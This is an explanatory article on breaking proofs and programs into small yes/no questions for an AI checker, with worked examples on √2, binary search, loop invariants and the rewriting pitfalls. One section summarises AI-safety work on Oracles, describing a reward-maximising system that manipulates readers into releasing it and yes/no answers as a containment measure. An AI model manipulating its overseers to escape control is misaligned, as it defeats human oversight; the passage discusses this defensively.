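# Splitting human-written proofs and programs into small claims an AI can check

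## What is split, and who answers the questions

A mathematician with a 60-page proof, or an engineer with a 5,000-line program, can ask an AI system to check the work before anyone relies on it. Suppose the AI may answer only yes or no. The mathematician can ask whether the whole proof is correct, or she can split it into several hundred small claims and ask whether each one follows from the claims it rests on. Splitting takes far more work to set up, but each question is short, and a "no" applies to a specific place in the text.

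Proofs still need such checking after experts have read them. The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes two incorrect results that got past the referees of the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals. One was a 1994 result on the Busemann–Petty problem, which concerns the volumes of convex bodies. The other was the main result of a 2004 paper, which was retracted only in 2023, although a counterexample had been found in 2006.

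### Proofs, programs, plans and their parts

A proof establishes a mathematical statement in steps, each of which must follow from the definitions, the stated assumptions or something the author has already proved. Long proofs usually contain lemmas, smaller statements that the author proves separately and uses later. A program is a set of instructions for a computer. It is correct if it meets its specification, a statement of what it should do (for example, "given any list of numbers, return the same numbers in increasing order"). A plan is a sequence of actions meant to reach a goal from a given starting point. It works if each action is possible when its turn comes and the goal has been achieved after the last one.

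A very short proof shows how the splitting goes. The statement is that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n, and the proof has four claims:

- A: n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1).
- B: n³ − n is even.
- C: n³ − n is divisible by 3.
- D: n³ − n is divisible by 6.

Claim A is algebra. B uses A and the fact that one of any two consecutive whole numbers, such as n − 1 and n, is even. C uses A and the fact that one of any three consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 3. D uses B and C. A dependency graph is a diagram of these relations, with one point per claim and an arrow from each claim to the claims it uses. Here, arrows run from D to B and C, and from B and C to A. Following the arrows must never lead from a claim back to itself, because the claim would then be used to prove itself. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026)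 use an AI to rewrite ordinary proofs into pieces with a graph of this kind, and their definition requires that the graph have no loops.

A local question is a yes/no question about one piece of the text, stated with everything needed to answer it. For claim D, it could be "A whole number is divisible by 2 and by 3. Must it be divisible by 6?" Answering this requires no knowledge of n³ − n. The checker is the AI system that answers the local questions. A verdict is its yes or no to one local question, and the overall verdict is the yes or no on the whole text. The decomposition is the list of local questions, together with the record of which depend on which.

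A checker can miss a flaw by accepting a wrong step, or raise a false alarm by rejecting a correct one. It would miss a flaw if it accepted the claim that any number divisible by 4 and by 6 is divisible by 24, since 12 is a counterexample. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, describes a false alarm in which the checker would not pass a valid proof about a subgroup of a certain Lie group. The proof left out the assumption that the subgroup was linear (roughly, that matrices can represent it), which specialists in that area take for granted. A missed flaw can let a false theorem through, whereas a false alarm takes the author some time to investigate. But that time adds up, since a false-alarm rate of 2 percent over 300 correct steps produces about six false alarms.

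Interactive theorem provers such as Lean avoid this kind of fallibility by accepting a proof only if every step follows mechanically from formal axioms. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, note that writing a proof for such a system is often harder than the most rigorous work on paper, and that engineers have used these systems mainly for hardware and for software where mistakes have serious consequences. Barkallah and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that formalising research mathematics can still take months or years of expert effort, even with a lot of help from AI. Asking local questions in ordinary language avoids most of that effort, but the checker can be wrong.

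### An AI that may only say yes or no

Current AI systems can write a full referee's report, but AI safety research offers one reason to limit them to a single word. Researchers in that field use the term Oracle for an AI system that only answers questions. They worry that a very capable Oracle could still do harm by manipulating the people who read its answers. Sarma and Hay list restricting the system to yes/no answers among the proposed countermeasures, along with physically containing it and resetting it after each question.

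*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) presents a simple model of the worry. The Oracle receives a question and picks one output from a set {o₁, …, oₙ, e}. If people read e, they end up releasing the system, and release gives it more reward than anything else could. An agent that maximises reward therefore picks e. The assumption is deliberately pessimistic, because a design that is safe with an arbitrarily intelligent system trying to escape should also be safe with a less dangerous one.

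Their low-bandwidth Oracle cannot pick e. The designers draw up a list L of answers known or strongly suspected to be safe, and the Oracle must choose from it. If the designers can estimate the length K of the shortest harmful message, L can consist of all messages shorter than K. In the most extreme version, L contains only "yes" and "no", and Armstrong and O'Rourke think it highly unlikely that either word would get the system released.

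The design requires an episodic reward, meaning that the system gains only from its next answer and has no stake in what happens many questions later. The reward also depends on how good the answer was, so somebody must be able to find that out. Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that the best questions for such an Oracle break down into small sub-questions, each of which people can verify independently before asking the next. They also warn that answers that are safe individually may be dangerous in combination. Their examples are about stock prices and research funding, but a proof seems a better fit than either, because a competent person can often verify a single step. A person who verified every answer would have no use for the Oracle, so some answers would have to go unverified for the arrangement to save any work.

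With a yes/no checker, splitting is also the only way to learn where a flaw is, because a single verdict on the whole text carries at most one bit of information. If exactly one of 300 steps is wrong, finding it takes at least nine questions, since eight answers can distinguish only 2⁸ = 256 possibilities.

Checkers of this narrow kind already exist, though nobody built them with escape in mind. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies systems such as Jev, which return only a choice from a list, a true or false, or a score. The larger of the two such models that Duan and colleagues built answers a typical query in about 0.11 seconds on one graphics processor, so 300 in a row would take about half a minute. On a benchmark of 10,938 questions from ten fields, it was right 79 percent of the time, roughly level with general language models that reason at length before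 they answer. Most of those questions have nothing to do with proofs, so the percentage shouldn't be applied to proof checking. Decision models did best when the input contained the evidence for the answer, and fell behind where they needed specialist knowledge of medicine, finance or law. This gives some support for stating each local question with everything needed to answer it.

Most experiments on proofs use ordinary language models as checkers. Barkallah and colleagues, for example, used GPT-5.4 mini for most of their tests and had it either accept a piece or describe the error.

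### Reasons to split without any distrust of the AI

People who aren't worried about manipulation can let the AI read all 60 pages and write as much as it likes. They split texts too, partly because AI systems often handle long inputs less well than short ones, a problem known as context rot. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) measured how well language models judge factual claims when the input contains the correct evidence. Average accuracy tended to fall as the input grew from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), although two of the models did worse at 4,000 than at 8,000. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on questions about documents of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and all but one did worse on the longer input. The model that did best at 128,000 tokens still dropped from 95.5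 to 90.5 percent.

However, similar statements in a long text may hurt a model's accuracy more than the length does. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text, asked for the code, and varied only the surrounding text. Padding with random words or numbers had almost no effect on one small model, whose accuracy was still at least 0.96 at 32,000 tokens. When Liu filled the same space with other statements in the same format, some of which gave the river a different code, accuracy fell to between 0.11 and 0.21 at lengths of 8,000 tokens and more. Liu tested only look-up, on models of at most 3 billion parameters, and leaves open whether length by itself harms reasoning. A long proof contains very little neutral padding but many near-copies, such as the same letter with a new meaning in section 5, or two bounds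 on one quantity under slightly different assumptions. If Liu's result carries over to proofs, a local question helps mainly because it leaves out these near-copies, and less because it is short.

Barkallah and colleagues give an example of this kind of error from a machine-written solution to a 2024 olympiad problem. An early proposition establishes that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later lemma uses the proposition as if it meant that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. A reader deep in a long argument can easily miss the error, which is plain when the two statements are side by side. Sun calls the general problem "context poisoning", in which plausible surrounding text hides a faulty step.

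In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had language models write proofs in a simple formal logic. The models often wrote faulty inferences that they rejected when given the same inferences in isolation. The isolation may not explain the whole difference, because writing a step and judging it are different tasks.

Barkallah and colleagues prove a bound on how much a checker must read to judge one piece of a split proof. Suppose the assumptions, conclusion and argument of each piece have length at most L, and pieces are nested (a lemma within a proposition, say) at most D levels deep. A piece can cite at most L others, because each citation takes up at least one character, and it inherits assumptions from at most D enclosing levels. The checker's input for that piece therefore has length at most a constant times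 L(L + D + 1), regardless of the number of pieces. If L and D stay fixed, a proof ten times as long needs about ten times as many questions, but the limit on each question's length stays the same. A single question about the whole proof would be ten times as long. The theorem does not establish how often the checker is right, and it makes the substantial assumption that somebody has already split the proof well.

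For programs, the evidence points the same way but is weaker. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) had five language models look for bugs in 150 proposed code changes. They scored the models by F1, a number between 0 and 1 that is high only if a model finds most of the real bugs and raises few false alarms. The best model's score fell from 0.657 on changes of under 10 lines to 0.043 on changes of over 150 lines. But the short changes were mostly artificial, with one planted bug each, while all the long ones came from real projects, so we can't tell whether length or realism caused the drop. Scores were highest on changes of 10 to 50 lines, though there were only ten of these. This may mean that a piece can be too small to judge. One of the three researchers works for VibeOps, which makes an AI code reviewer.

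Long inputs are a problem in ordinary code review as well. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) examined 330,343 proposed multi-file changes to projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Reviewers gave less attention to larger changes, and files later in the list more often contained bugs that the review had missed.

The other reason to split is to show the author where the error is, which a bare "no" does not do. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that one wrong assertion in a proof can make everything after it "locally valid but globally unsound", so most of the steps in a broken proof may be fine. What the author does next depends on which part is broken. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had publicly corrected an error. A correct overall verdict on two of the original papers would have been "no" in both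 cases, but their revision notes describe different consequences. In one, the proof of Lemma 5 had overlooked one of two equations, and the author wrote that the error affects the main result, which may or may not be true. In the other, Lemma 4.1 contained a miscalculation, and correcting it left the main results unchanged.

The dependency graph helps tell such cases apart, because a flaw in one claim puts in doubt every claim that depends on it, directly or indirectly. In the four-claim proof, an error in A puts every claim above it in doubt, while an error in C affects D but not B.

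The arguments for splitting so far do not settle whether it works. It is unclear whether checkers answer the small questions more reliably than the large one, by enough to justify the effort. Even if they do, a yes to every small question may not establish that the whole text is correct. Four correct verdicts establish that n³ − n is divisible by 6 only if the four questions cover everything the argument relies on, and a gap is easy to overlook in a decomposition with several hundred entries. Somebody also has to confirm that the questions match what the author wrote and that the answers can be trusted, and it is far from obvious that a person can do this without checking the whole proof again by hand.

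## Turning one step of a proof into a yes/no question

A number is irrational if it does not equal a fraction of two whole numbers. The usual proof that √2 is irrational is short enough to split completely into small claims. It assumes that √2 equals a fraction and reduces that fraction to lowest terms, a/b, so no whole number above 1 divides both a and b. It then shows that 2 divides both, which is a contradiction.

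The table below splits this proof into six claims and turns each into a local question with its premises. The last column repeats the argument with 4 in place of 2, as if to prove that √4 is irrational. Where the table has "the lemma", the actual question would contain its full statement.

| Claim | Question for √2 | Question for √4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lemma | n is a whole number and 2 divides n². Must 2 divide n? (Yes) | n is a whole number and 4 divides n². Must 4 divide n? (No) |
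| Lowest terms | √2 is a fraction of whole numbers. Does it equal some a/b in lowest terms? (Yes) | √4 is a fraction of whole numbers. Does it equal some a/b in lowest terms? (Yes) |
| Squaring | √2 = a/b. Must a² = 2b²? (Yes) | √4 = a/b. Must a² = 4b²? (Yes) |
| Divisor of a | a² = 2b², and the lemma holds. Must 2 divide a? (Yes) | a² = 4b², and the lemma holds. Must 4 divide a? (Yes) |
| Divisor of b | a² = 2b², 2 divides a, and the lemma holds. Must 2 divide b? (Yes) | a² = 4b², 4 divides a, and the lemma holds. Must 4 divide b? (Yes) |
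| Contradiction | 2 divides a and b, and a/b is in lowest terms. Is that impossible? (Yes) | 4 divides a and b, and a/b is in lowest terms. Is that impossible? (Yes) |

The claim about b takes a little algebra. If a = 2k, then 4k² = 2b², so b² = 2k² and the lemma applies to b. The algebra also works with 4 in place of 2. If a = 4k, then 16k² = 4b², so b² = 4k².

Since √4 is 2, which is a fraction (2/1), something in the last column must be wrong. The only error is the lemma, which fails when n = 2 because 4 divides n² but not n. The checker can find this counterexample without knowing anything about square roots. The other five answers are still yes because each of those steps would be valid if the lemma were true.

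The lemma holds for 2 because the square of an odd number is odd: (2m + 1)² = 2(2m² + 2m) + 1. A similar argument for 4 would have to cover every number not divisible by 4, and it fails for 2, 6 and 10, whose squares are divisible by 4. In general, the step from "d divides n²" to "d divides n" is valid exactly when no perfect square greater than 1 divides d. The proof therefore also works for √6, but not for √8. Since √8 is still irrational, a "no" to the lemma for 8 would mean that the proof fails, not that the theorem is false.

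The number of "no" answers depends on how one splits the text. An author might not state the lemma and instead write "4 divides a², so 4 divides a" and later "4 divides b², so 4 divides b". Splitting this proof sentence by sentence gives two "no" answers for one mistake.

Asking whether something "must" be true also fails when the premises cannot all hold, because in strict logic everything follows from them. For example, no whole numbers a and b satisfy √2 = a/b, so the answer to "Suppose √2 = a/b for whole numbers a and b. Must b be prime?" is yes. A checker that took the question literally could pass any step made under that assumption. One remedy is to supply only the premises that the step uses. "The number a is whole and 2 divides a². Must 2 divide a?" avoids the problem because many numbers satisfy its premises. Another remedy is to show the checker the author's reason and ask whether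 it is a good one.

### Premises, conclusion and argument

Barkallah and colleagues include the proof author's reason for the claim in every question. They call their split proofs pseudo-formal and build them from modules. A module is a triple (P, c, π), where P is the set of premises, c is the conclusion and π is the argument from P to c. All three are written in ordinary mathematical prose. For the claim about a, c is "2 divides a" and π is "2 divides a², because a² = 2b²; now apply the lemma".

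When π cites other modules, the checker is also given their premises and conclusions, but not their arguments. It assumes the conclusions but must check that the premises hold at this point in the proof. For example, the lemma is about whole numbers, so an author can apply it to the whole number a but not to √2, which has an even square but isn't a whole number.

Two diagrams connect the modules. The dependency graph G has an arrow from each module to every module whose conclusion its argument cites. The other diagram, T, records which modules inherit assumptions from others, since mathematicians write "in this section, let S be a vector space" once and then rely on it for pages. A module can use its own premises and those of every module above it in T.

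In the √2 proof, one module could read "Suppose √2 = a/b in lowest terms. Then there is a contradiction." The claims about a and b belong inside this module and inherit its supposition. The lemma belongs outside because it concerns every whole number n. The module cites the claim that 2 divides b, so G has an arrow from the module to the claim. The claim takes its assumptions from the module, so T has an arrow from the claim to the module. G and T need to be separate diagrams because combining them would create a loop, even though the proof is sound.

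Barkallah and colleagues require T to be a forest, meaning each module has at most one parent. With two parents, a module might inherit "let n be odd" from one and "let n be even" from the other.

The example of √4 also shows why G must have no cycles. Suppose a text argues that √4 is irrational because half of √4 is irrational, and elsewhere that half of √4 is irrational because √4 is. Both inferences are valid, since halving or doubling an irrational number gives an irrational number. The correct answer to both local questions is therefore yes, but both claims are false, because √4 is 2 and half of it is 1. The only fault is that the two claims cite each other, which no question about a single step can reveal. If G has no cycles, one can always order the modules so that each comes after everything it cites.

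### Where the premises come from

Sun sorts the material behind a step by its origin. Let a be the step's assertion. (In this paragraph the letter does not stand for the numerator.) The first set, Γ, contains statements from the text itself, including ones that the author left implicit. The second, Σ, contains non-trivial results from outside the text, such as published theorems. The third, T, contains trivial background like the rules of arithmetic, and has nothing to do with the forest above. The step is valid if all the statements in the sets are sound and

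Γ ∪ Σ ⊢_T a,

which means that a follows from Γ and Σ together, with T supplying the routine moves.

Sun splits the √2 proof into 15 steps and works out two of them. The first concludes that the numerator a is even. For this step, Γ contains "a² is even" and the unstated fact that a is a whole number, Σ contains the lemma because Sun's version uses it without proving it, and T is empty. The second substitutes a = 2k into 2b² = a² to get 2b² = 4k². Here Γ contains a = 2k and 2b² = a², Σ is empty, and T contains ordinary algebra.

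Each set should contain only what the step needs. Statements in Γ must also still be in force, so an assumption made for one case of a proof cannot be used in the next case. The rule for Σ is stricter, since every statement in it needs a proof or a precise source, and the checker has to confirm that the statement applies to the step.

Sun illustrates the reason for this rule with a machine-written proof about covering spaces. One step relied on the general statement that the Euler characteristic, a number that topologists attach to a shape, doubles when one space covers another twice over. As with 4 and the lemma, the step correctly applied a false general statement, since the doubling claim fails for the infinite spaces in question. A checker that looked only at the deduction would have passed the step.

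### Lamport's structured proofs and de Bruijn's vernacular

People proposed splitting proofs this way for human readers long before language models existed. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport wanted proofs in which every step has a name, every justification lists the steps it uses, and the reader can expand any step into a smaller proof. His main example in *How to Write a Proof* (1993) is the irrationality of √2. The top level has four steps: take r with r² = 2 and write it as m/n, where m and n have no common divisor; show that 2 divides m; show that 2 divides n; conclude that √2 is irrational. The full proof has 17 numbered steps on three levels and still assumes the lemma without proof.

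His numbering also determines which earlier steps a proof may cite. In the sequel, *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, Lamport (2011) explains that the proof of step 3.3.4 should use only steps 1, 2, 3.1, 3.2, and 3.3.1 to 3.3.3. It should not use step 2.4.1, which also comes earlier, because that step may depend on an assumption made only within step 2. The forest of inherited assumptions in a pseudo-formal proof serves the same purpose.

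Lamport came to the style through proofs about algorithms in which several processes run at once. In a note on *How to Write a Proof*, he recalls that he began by writing lemmas and prose like everybody else, and lost track of what he had and had not proved. When he and Martín Abadi rewrote the proofs in one of their papers, they found serious mistakes in almost all of them, though the theorems were correct. In their next collaboration, they repeatedly found that their conjectures were false.

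Lamport gives another example, a half-page proof of the Schroeder–Bernstein theorem (a basic result about the sizes of infinite sets) in a well-known topology textbook. He first found an error in it while expanding the proof for a class. About twenty years later, he reread the proof several times and found nothing wrong. When he began rewriting it as a structured proof, he found the error again within minutes.

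These stories come from Lamport, who invented the method, but he also reports a less flattering one. A mathematician wrote a structured version of the same proof and did not find the error. He found it only when he typed the proof up for Lamport to read, after hours of work. The format seems to help people who already doubt each step. Mathematicians have mostly not used it. In a note on *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, Lamport says his second audience of mathematicians was calmer than the first, but still not ready to try it.

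In *Computer-Hindered Verification (Humans Can Do It Too)*, Lamport places hand-checked structured proofs between ordinary prose, which makes it easy to "prove" false theorems, and mechanical proof checkers, which make it very difficult to prove true ones. The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn had also worked on something between the two. According to Sun, de Bruijn's mathematical vernacular is a language with a formal grammar that keeps the natural "resting points" of an argument, and he meant it as a step towards fully coded systems such as his Automath. Sun borrows the idea of resting points for the steps of a split proof, but not de Bruijn's grammar.

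### What "follows" means

Each question in the table asks whether something "must" be so. A fully formal system has an exact test for this, which is whether some sequence of its permitted rules leads to the conclusion. Mathematicians rarely write steps as small as those rules require. A textbook proof would go straight from "U is a subset of V and x belongs to U" to "x belongs to V". Dietrich and Buckley (2008), in *Verification of human-level proof steps in mathematics education*, count seven steps for this in natural deduction, a formal system whose rules each make one small change to a formula.

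They were building software to tutor students in writing proofs, and needed a definition of a correct step that suited how students write. Their program starts from the current state of the proof and tries every inference it can make, then every inference it can make from the results, down to a fixed depth. Each inference applies a whole definition or theorem, so the subset example counts as one inference. If the search reaches the student's step, the step is correct.

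The depth limit sets how much a student may leave out, and Dietrich and Buckley think it should reflect the student's experience. It also ensures that the program stops, since a search for a proof of a false statement could otherwise go on forever. But because of the limit, a "no" may mean either that the step is wrong or that it is right but too big to prove within the limit.

Lamport proposes a more open-ended test, in which a curious child sits next to the author and asks "Why?" after every assertion. His example is a calculus textbook's proof that a function with positive derivative is increasing. When the child asks why the Mean Value Theorem applies in one step, and in particular why the function is continuous, the author has to point to a theorem 36 pages earlier that the proof never mentioned. Lamport argues that a mathematician should be able to keep answering down to the axioms,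 though nobody writes a proof out that far. His rule for where to stop, in *How to Write a Proof*, is to expand the proof until the lowest-level statements are obvious, and then expand once more.

Expansion on demand seems the more practical test for an AI checker, because a language model has no fixed list of inferences to search through. Sun uses a version of this test in which the checker has to write out a longer derivation of the same assertion by the same route. If the checker fails, there is reason to suspect that the step contains a gap or an error. Checkers must still judge when a step is obvious enough to need no further expansion, and they may disagree.

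Some sentences in a proof assert nothing, so they are neither true nor false. The only yes/no question to ask about them is whether they are sensible moves. One of Dietrich and Buckley's students, who was proving that two sets of pairs are equal, began with "let (x, y) be in" the first set. The human tutor marked this as correct. He could see that the student meant to show that each set contains the other and was starting one half. Dietrich and Buckley's program kept several readings of such a step until later steps ruled some out.

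Wirtz (2026), in *Autoformalizations in Naproche with Large Language Models*, describes ForTheL, a controlled form of mathematical English that distinguishes between assumptions, axioms, and claims that need a proof. Only the claims call for a verdict. Wirtz translates a short lecture-note proof that n + 0 = n for every natural number n, and finds a premise that the notes leave out. One line applies an addition rule for natural numbers to 0, so the formal version must also cite the axiom that 0 is a natural number. Human readers don't need this premise stated, but a local question has to include it, or the checker has to supply it.

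### Gaps and errors

A proof has a gap where the author has not given enough of a reason, and an error where something the author wrote is false. "4 divides n², so 4 divides n" is an error, because it fails for n = 2. "6 divides n², so 6 divides n" is true, but an author who gives no reason for it has left a gap. An expert can fill this gap in seconds by noting that 2 and 3 are prime and both divide n², so both divide n, and therefore 6 does. An author might also give a false reason for this true conclusion, as in "6 divides n², so 6 divides n, because 6 is prime".

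We have to ask a yes/no checker two questions to tell these apart. The answer to "Must 6 divide n?" is yes for both authors who wrote about 6. The answer to "Does the stated reason show it?" is no for the author who called 6 a prime.

When the checker of Barkallah and colleagues rejects a module, it must choose one of three labels. A "genuine gap" is a missing reason that would take a substantial new argument to supply. An "acceptable elision" is a missing reason that an expert would not need. A "local repair" is a wrong reason for a step that is right, or that a small correction would make right. This label fits the author who called 6 a prime. A step that is false beyond repair has no label of its own and would presumably count as a genuine gap. The labels record how much work the author has left, but not whether anyone has shown the step to be false.

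Sun makes this distinction by labeling each step open, verified or flawed. Every step starts as open. It becomes verified once the checker has written out a complete derivation and has a proof or source for every outside result. It becomes flawed only if the checker can produce a witness, such as a counterexample, an invalid inference or a theorem whose conditions do not hold. A second pass then tries to refute the witness, and if it succeeds, the step returns to open. Failing to finish a derivation does not count as a witness, so a step that is too hard for the checker stays open.

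However, a step still open at the end counts against the proof. If the checker resumes work five times in a row without verifying or subdividing anything, it rejects the whole text. An author who sees only the overall verdict can't tell whether the checker refuted the proof or stopped making progress. The record for each step shows which happened, so it seems a mistake to discard it.

Counting gaps as failures is harsh on authors but defensible because, as Lamport warns, every gap could hide an error that makes the entire result wrong. His calculus example opens with "Let a and b be two points in the interval with a < b." Read literally, this claims that two such points exist, but the textbook's definition allows an interval with a single point or none. A mathematician sees that this does no harm, because a function on a single point is increasing anyway. Lamport removes the objection by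 writing that "it suffices to assume" that a and b are such points. The gap didn't affect the theorem, but someone had to check the rest of the proof to establish that.

### How much to ask about, and how much to show

The √2 proof can be split into 4, 6, 15 or 17 steps, and no single number is correct. In *Graph of Verification*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe any way of splitting as a choice of granularity and context. Granularity is how large a piece each question covers, and context is how much of the remaining text the checker sees with it. They developed this scheme for reasoning written by language models, but both choices arise for any proof.

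At the finest granularity, each question covers one inference, such as a single line of algebra, so a "no" points to an exact location. Prose is often hard to split this finely, because a sentence may assert two things at once or the reason for a claim may come three sentences later. At a coarser granularity, each question covers a paragraph or a whole lemma. This takes fewer questions and keeps the author's structure intact, but after a "no" the author has to search the whole passage for the problem. At the coarsest, one question covers the entire text and yields only the overall verdict.

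Fang and colleagues vary the size of the pieces with the text, from single statements in formal calculations to paragraphs in ordinary prose. They require each larger piece to be a complete unit of thought and to come after everything it depends on. Barkallah and colleagues guard against splits in which the only proposition under a theorem restates the theorem, because these add a question without making anything easier.

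Showing the checker only the premises that a step needs involves a similar tradeoff. The checker has little to distract it, but somebody must pick out those premises, and leaving one out can change the answer. For example, the answer to "The number a is whole and a² is even. Must a be even?" is yes, but without the premise that a is whole, the answer is no, since a could be √2. The checker would correctly answer no, and the author would get a false alarm about a correct step. Sun's example lists this premise as one that the text leaves implicit.

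If the checker sees everything that came before, no premise can go missing. But the input is then long again and includes the near-copies of statements that local questions are supposed to leave out. Fang and colleagues consider the larger context safer for loosely written text. A test by Barkallah and colleagues on machine-written solutions partly supports this view, since a checker that saw only one step and the problem statement did worse than one that also saw the whole solution. Fang and colleagues' own modules are a compromise in which the checker sees a lemma-sized piece, the assumptions it inherits and the statements it cites.

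Splitting a proof more finely also makes it harder to get the context right, because smaller pieces rely on more statements from outside themselves. A lemma that contains its own definitions and intermediate steps needs only a few premises from elsewhere, but each line inside it may need several.

### Whether the question matches the text

All of this assumes that the questions are about what the author wrote. Usually an AI writes them, and a language model that restates a faulty argument may well fix the mistake. Suppose the author writes "6 divides a², so 6 divides a, because 6 is prime", and the model restates this as "6 divides a², so 2 and 3 both divide a, so 6 divides a". The checker correctly answers yes to the restated version, and the author is told that her proof is fine even though it still claims that 6 is prime.

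Repairing a false claim can also move the flaw to a later step. In the √4 proof, a rewriter might turn the false claim "4 divides a" into the true claim "2 divides a". Then a = 2k, so 4k² = 4b² and b² = k², which doesn't determine whether 2 divides b. The checker now rejects the claim about b, and the author looks for the mistake there instead of in the original claim about a.

Rewriting can also introduce errors. If the rewriter leaves out the fact that a/b is in lowest terms, the last question in the table becomes "2 divides a and b. Is that impossible?" The answer is no, although the proof is correct. This kind of error is easier to catch than a silent repair, because someone who gets a "no" will go back to the original text and see what is missing, while someone who gets a "yes" has no particular reason to look.

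Barkallah and colleagues tell the rewriter to keep the author's wording where possible and not to fix, strengthen or add anything. In a separate check, a model then compares each rewritten piece with the original. It looks for claims that have become stronger or weaker, missing or new arguments, symbols that have changed meaning, misreadings, and assumptions that have appeared or vanished. The model must judge only whether the two versions match and ignore whether the mathematics is right. This is also a local question, but about the text instead of the mathematics, and the model can still answer it incorrectly.

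As a simpler precaution, Sun requires every sentence with mathematical content to appear word for word in the record of at least one step, and forbids the checker from verifying a step by substituting a different argument. Because the record shows the original sentence beside its expansion, a reader can spot a repair without searching the paper. But these rules are instructions to a language model, and Sun notes that no program checks whether the model follows them.

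As a further safeguard, Barkallah and colleagues call the model again after the checker has finished with the modules. The model reads the original proof, the rewritten one and the list of errors the checker reported. It dismisses errors that apply only to the rewritten proof, and it may report errors that the rewriting hid. This could catch the author who thinks that 6 is prime, but the model has to read the whole proof at once, which splitting was supposed to avoid. In their experiments on competition problems, the rewriter gets only three attempts. If the comparison still finds a mismatch after the third, the checker uses the unfaithful version anyway, as long as it has the right format.

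## Questions for programs and plans

A proof consists largely of claims, so each step already contains a claim to ask about. A line of code such as `low = mid + 1` is an instruction, which is neither true nor false. Before anyone can ask a yes/no question about a program, someone has to state what should be true at particular points as it runs.

### Contracts and loop invariants

In 1967, the computer scientist Robert Floyd proposed attaching such statements to the arrows of a program's flowchart. Two years later, Tony Hoare turned the idea into a small logic. Its basic unit, in today's notation, is the triple

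{P} C {Q},

where C is a piece of code, P is its precondition and Q is its postcondition. The triple means that if P is true when C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. P and Q together form a contract, a statement of what a piece of code requires before it runs and guarantees afterwards. For example, the triple {x ≥ 0} x = x + 1 {x ≥ 1} corresponds to the local question "The whole number x is at least 0. A program adds 1 to x. Must x now be at least 1?"

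Splitting a program in two requires a statement R about the program's state between the halves. If {P} C₁ {R} and {R} C₂ {Q} are true, then {P} C₁; C₂ {Q} is too. R works like a lemma, since a checker judging C₂ needs R but not C₁.

Loops are harder because the number of passes can vary and may be too large to ask about each one. We can instead use a loop invariant, which is a statement that is true before and after every pass. Let I be the invariant, B the condition for starting another pass, and C the code inside the loop. Hoare's rule is that if {I and B} C {I} is true, then {I} while B do C {I and not B} is also true. One question about an arbitrary pass therefore covers all of them, as in the induction step of a proof by induction.

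*Dissect-and-Restore* (Wang, Guanciale and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a program that finds the largest sum of any unbroken stretch in a list of numbers. Its inner loop adds one number at a time to a variable `curr`, and the invariant is that `curr` equals the sum of the numbers read so far. An invariant can hold on every pass and still be useless, like the statement that `curr` is a whole number. The full program puts this loop inside another and needs three more invariants: some stretch has the best sum found so far, no stretch with an earlier starting point has a larger sum, and neither does any stretch checked so far from the current starting point.

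### Binary search in five questions

Binary search looks for a value, the key, in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part of the list where the key could be. In the version below, the list `a` has n entries at positions 0 to n − 1, and the division in line 4 rounds down.

```
1   low = 0
2   high = n - 1
3   while low <= high:
4       mid = (low + high) / 2
5       if a[mid] < key:
6           low = mid + 1
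7       else if a[mid] > key:
8           high = mid - 1
9       else: return mid
10  return "absent"
```

The precondition is that the list is in increasing order. The postcondition is that if the program returns a position, the key is at that position, and if it returns "absent", the key is not in the list. Line 9 establishes the first part of the postcondition, because the program reaches that line only when `a[mid]` equals the key. The rest depends on an invariant: `low` is at least 0, `high` is at most n − 1, and if the key is in the list, it is at some position from `low` to `high`.

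| Topic | Local question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | `low` is 0 and `high` is n − 1. Must the invariant hold? | Yes |
| Pass | The list is in order, the invariant holds, low ≤ mid ≤ high, and the key is not at `mid`. Must the invariant hold after lines 5 to 8? | Yes |
| Exit | The invariant holds and low > high. Must the key be absent from the list? | Yes |
| End | low ≤ mid ≤ high, and the key is not at `mid`. Must lines 5 to 8 make high − low smaller? | Yes |
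| Midpoint | 0 ≤ low ≤ high ≤ n − 1, and the program runs line 4. Must low ≤ mid ≤ high? | Yes for mathematical integers, no for 32-bit ones |

The answer to the Pass question is yes because the list is sorted. If the entry at `mid` is too small, so is every entry before it, and the program can discard them all. The End question matters because the number of remaining positions is a whole number and can't shrink forever, so the loop must stop.

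Each question catches a different mistake. If the author had written `low = mid` in line 6, the answer to the Pass question would still be yes, but the answer to the End question would be no. When `low` is 3 and `high` is 4, `mid` is 3, so the program can keep setting `low` to 3 without ever ending. If the author had written `low < high` in line 3, the loop could stop with one position left unexamined, and the answer to the Exit question would be no.

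It is often easy to confirm that a program is incorrect by running it on a case where it fails. A quiz in *Communications of the ACM* presented several faulty versions of a program, and one case of wrong behaviour was enough to refute each. The next version was correct, so readers had to give an argument for its correctness.

The Midpoint question matters for very long lists, where the sum of `low` and `high` can be too large to store. Most computers store an ordinary integer in 32 binary digits, so the largest value is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. In Java, a sum above that limit wraps around to a negative number. Suppose the list has 1.5 billion entries and the key is in the upper half. On the second pass, `low` is 750,000,000 and `high` is 1,499,999,999. Their sum is over the limit, so `mid` comes out at about −1.02 billion, which is not a valid position in a list.

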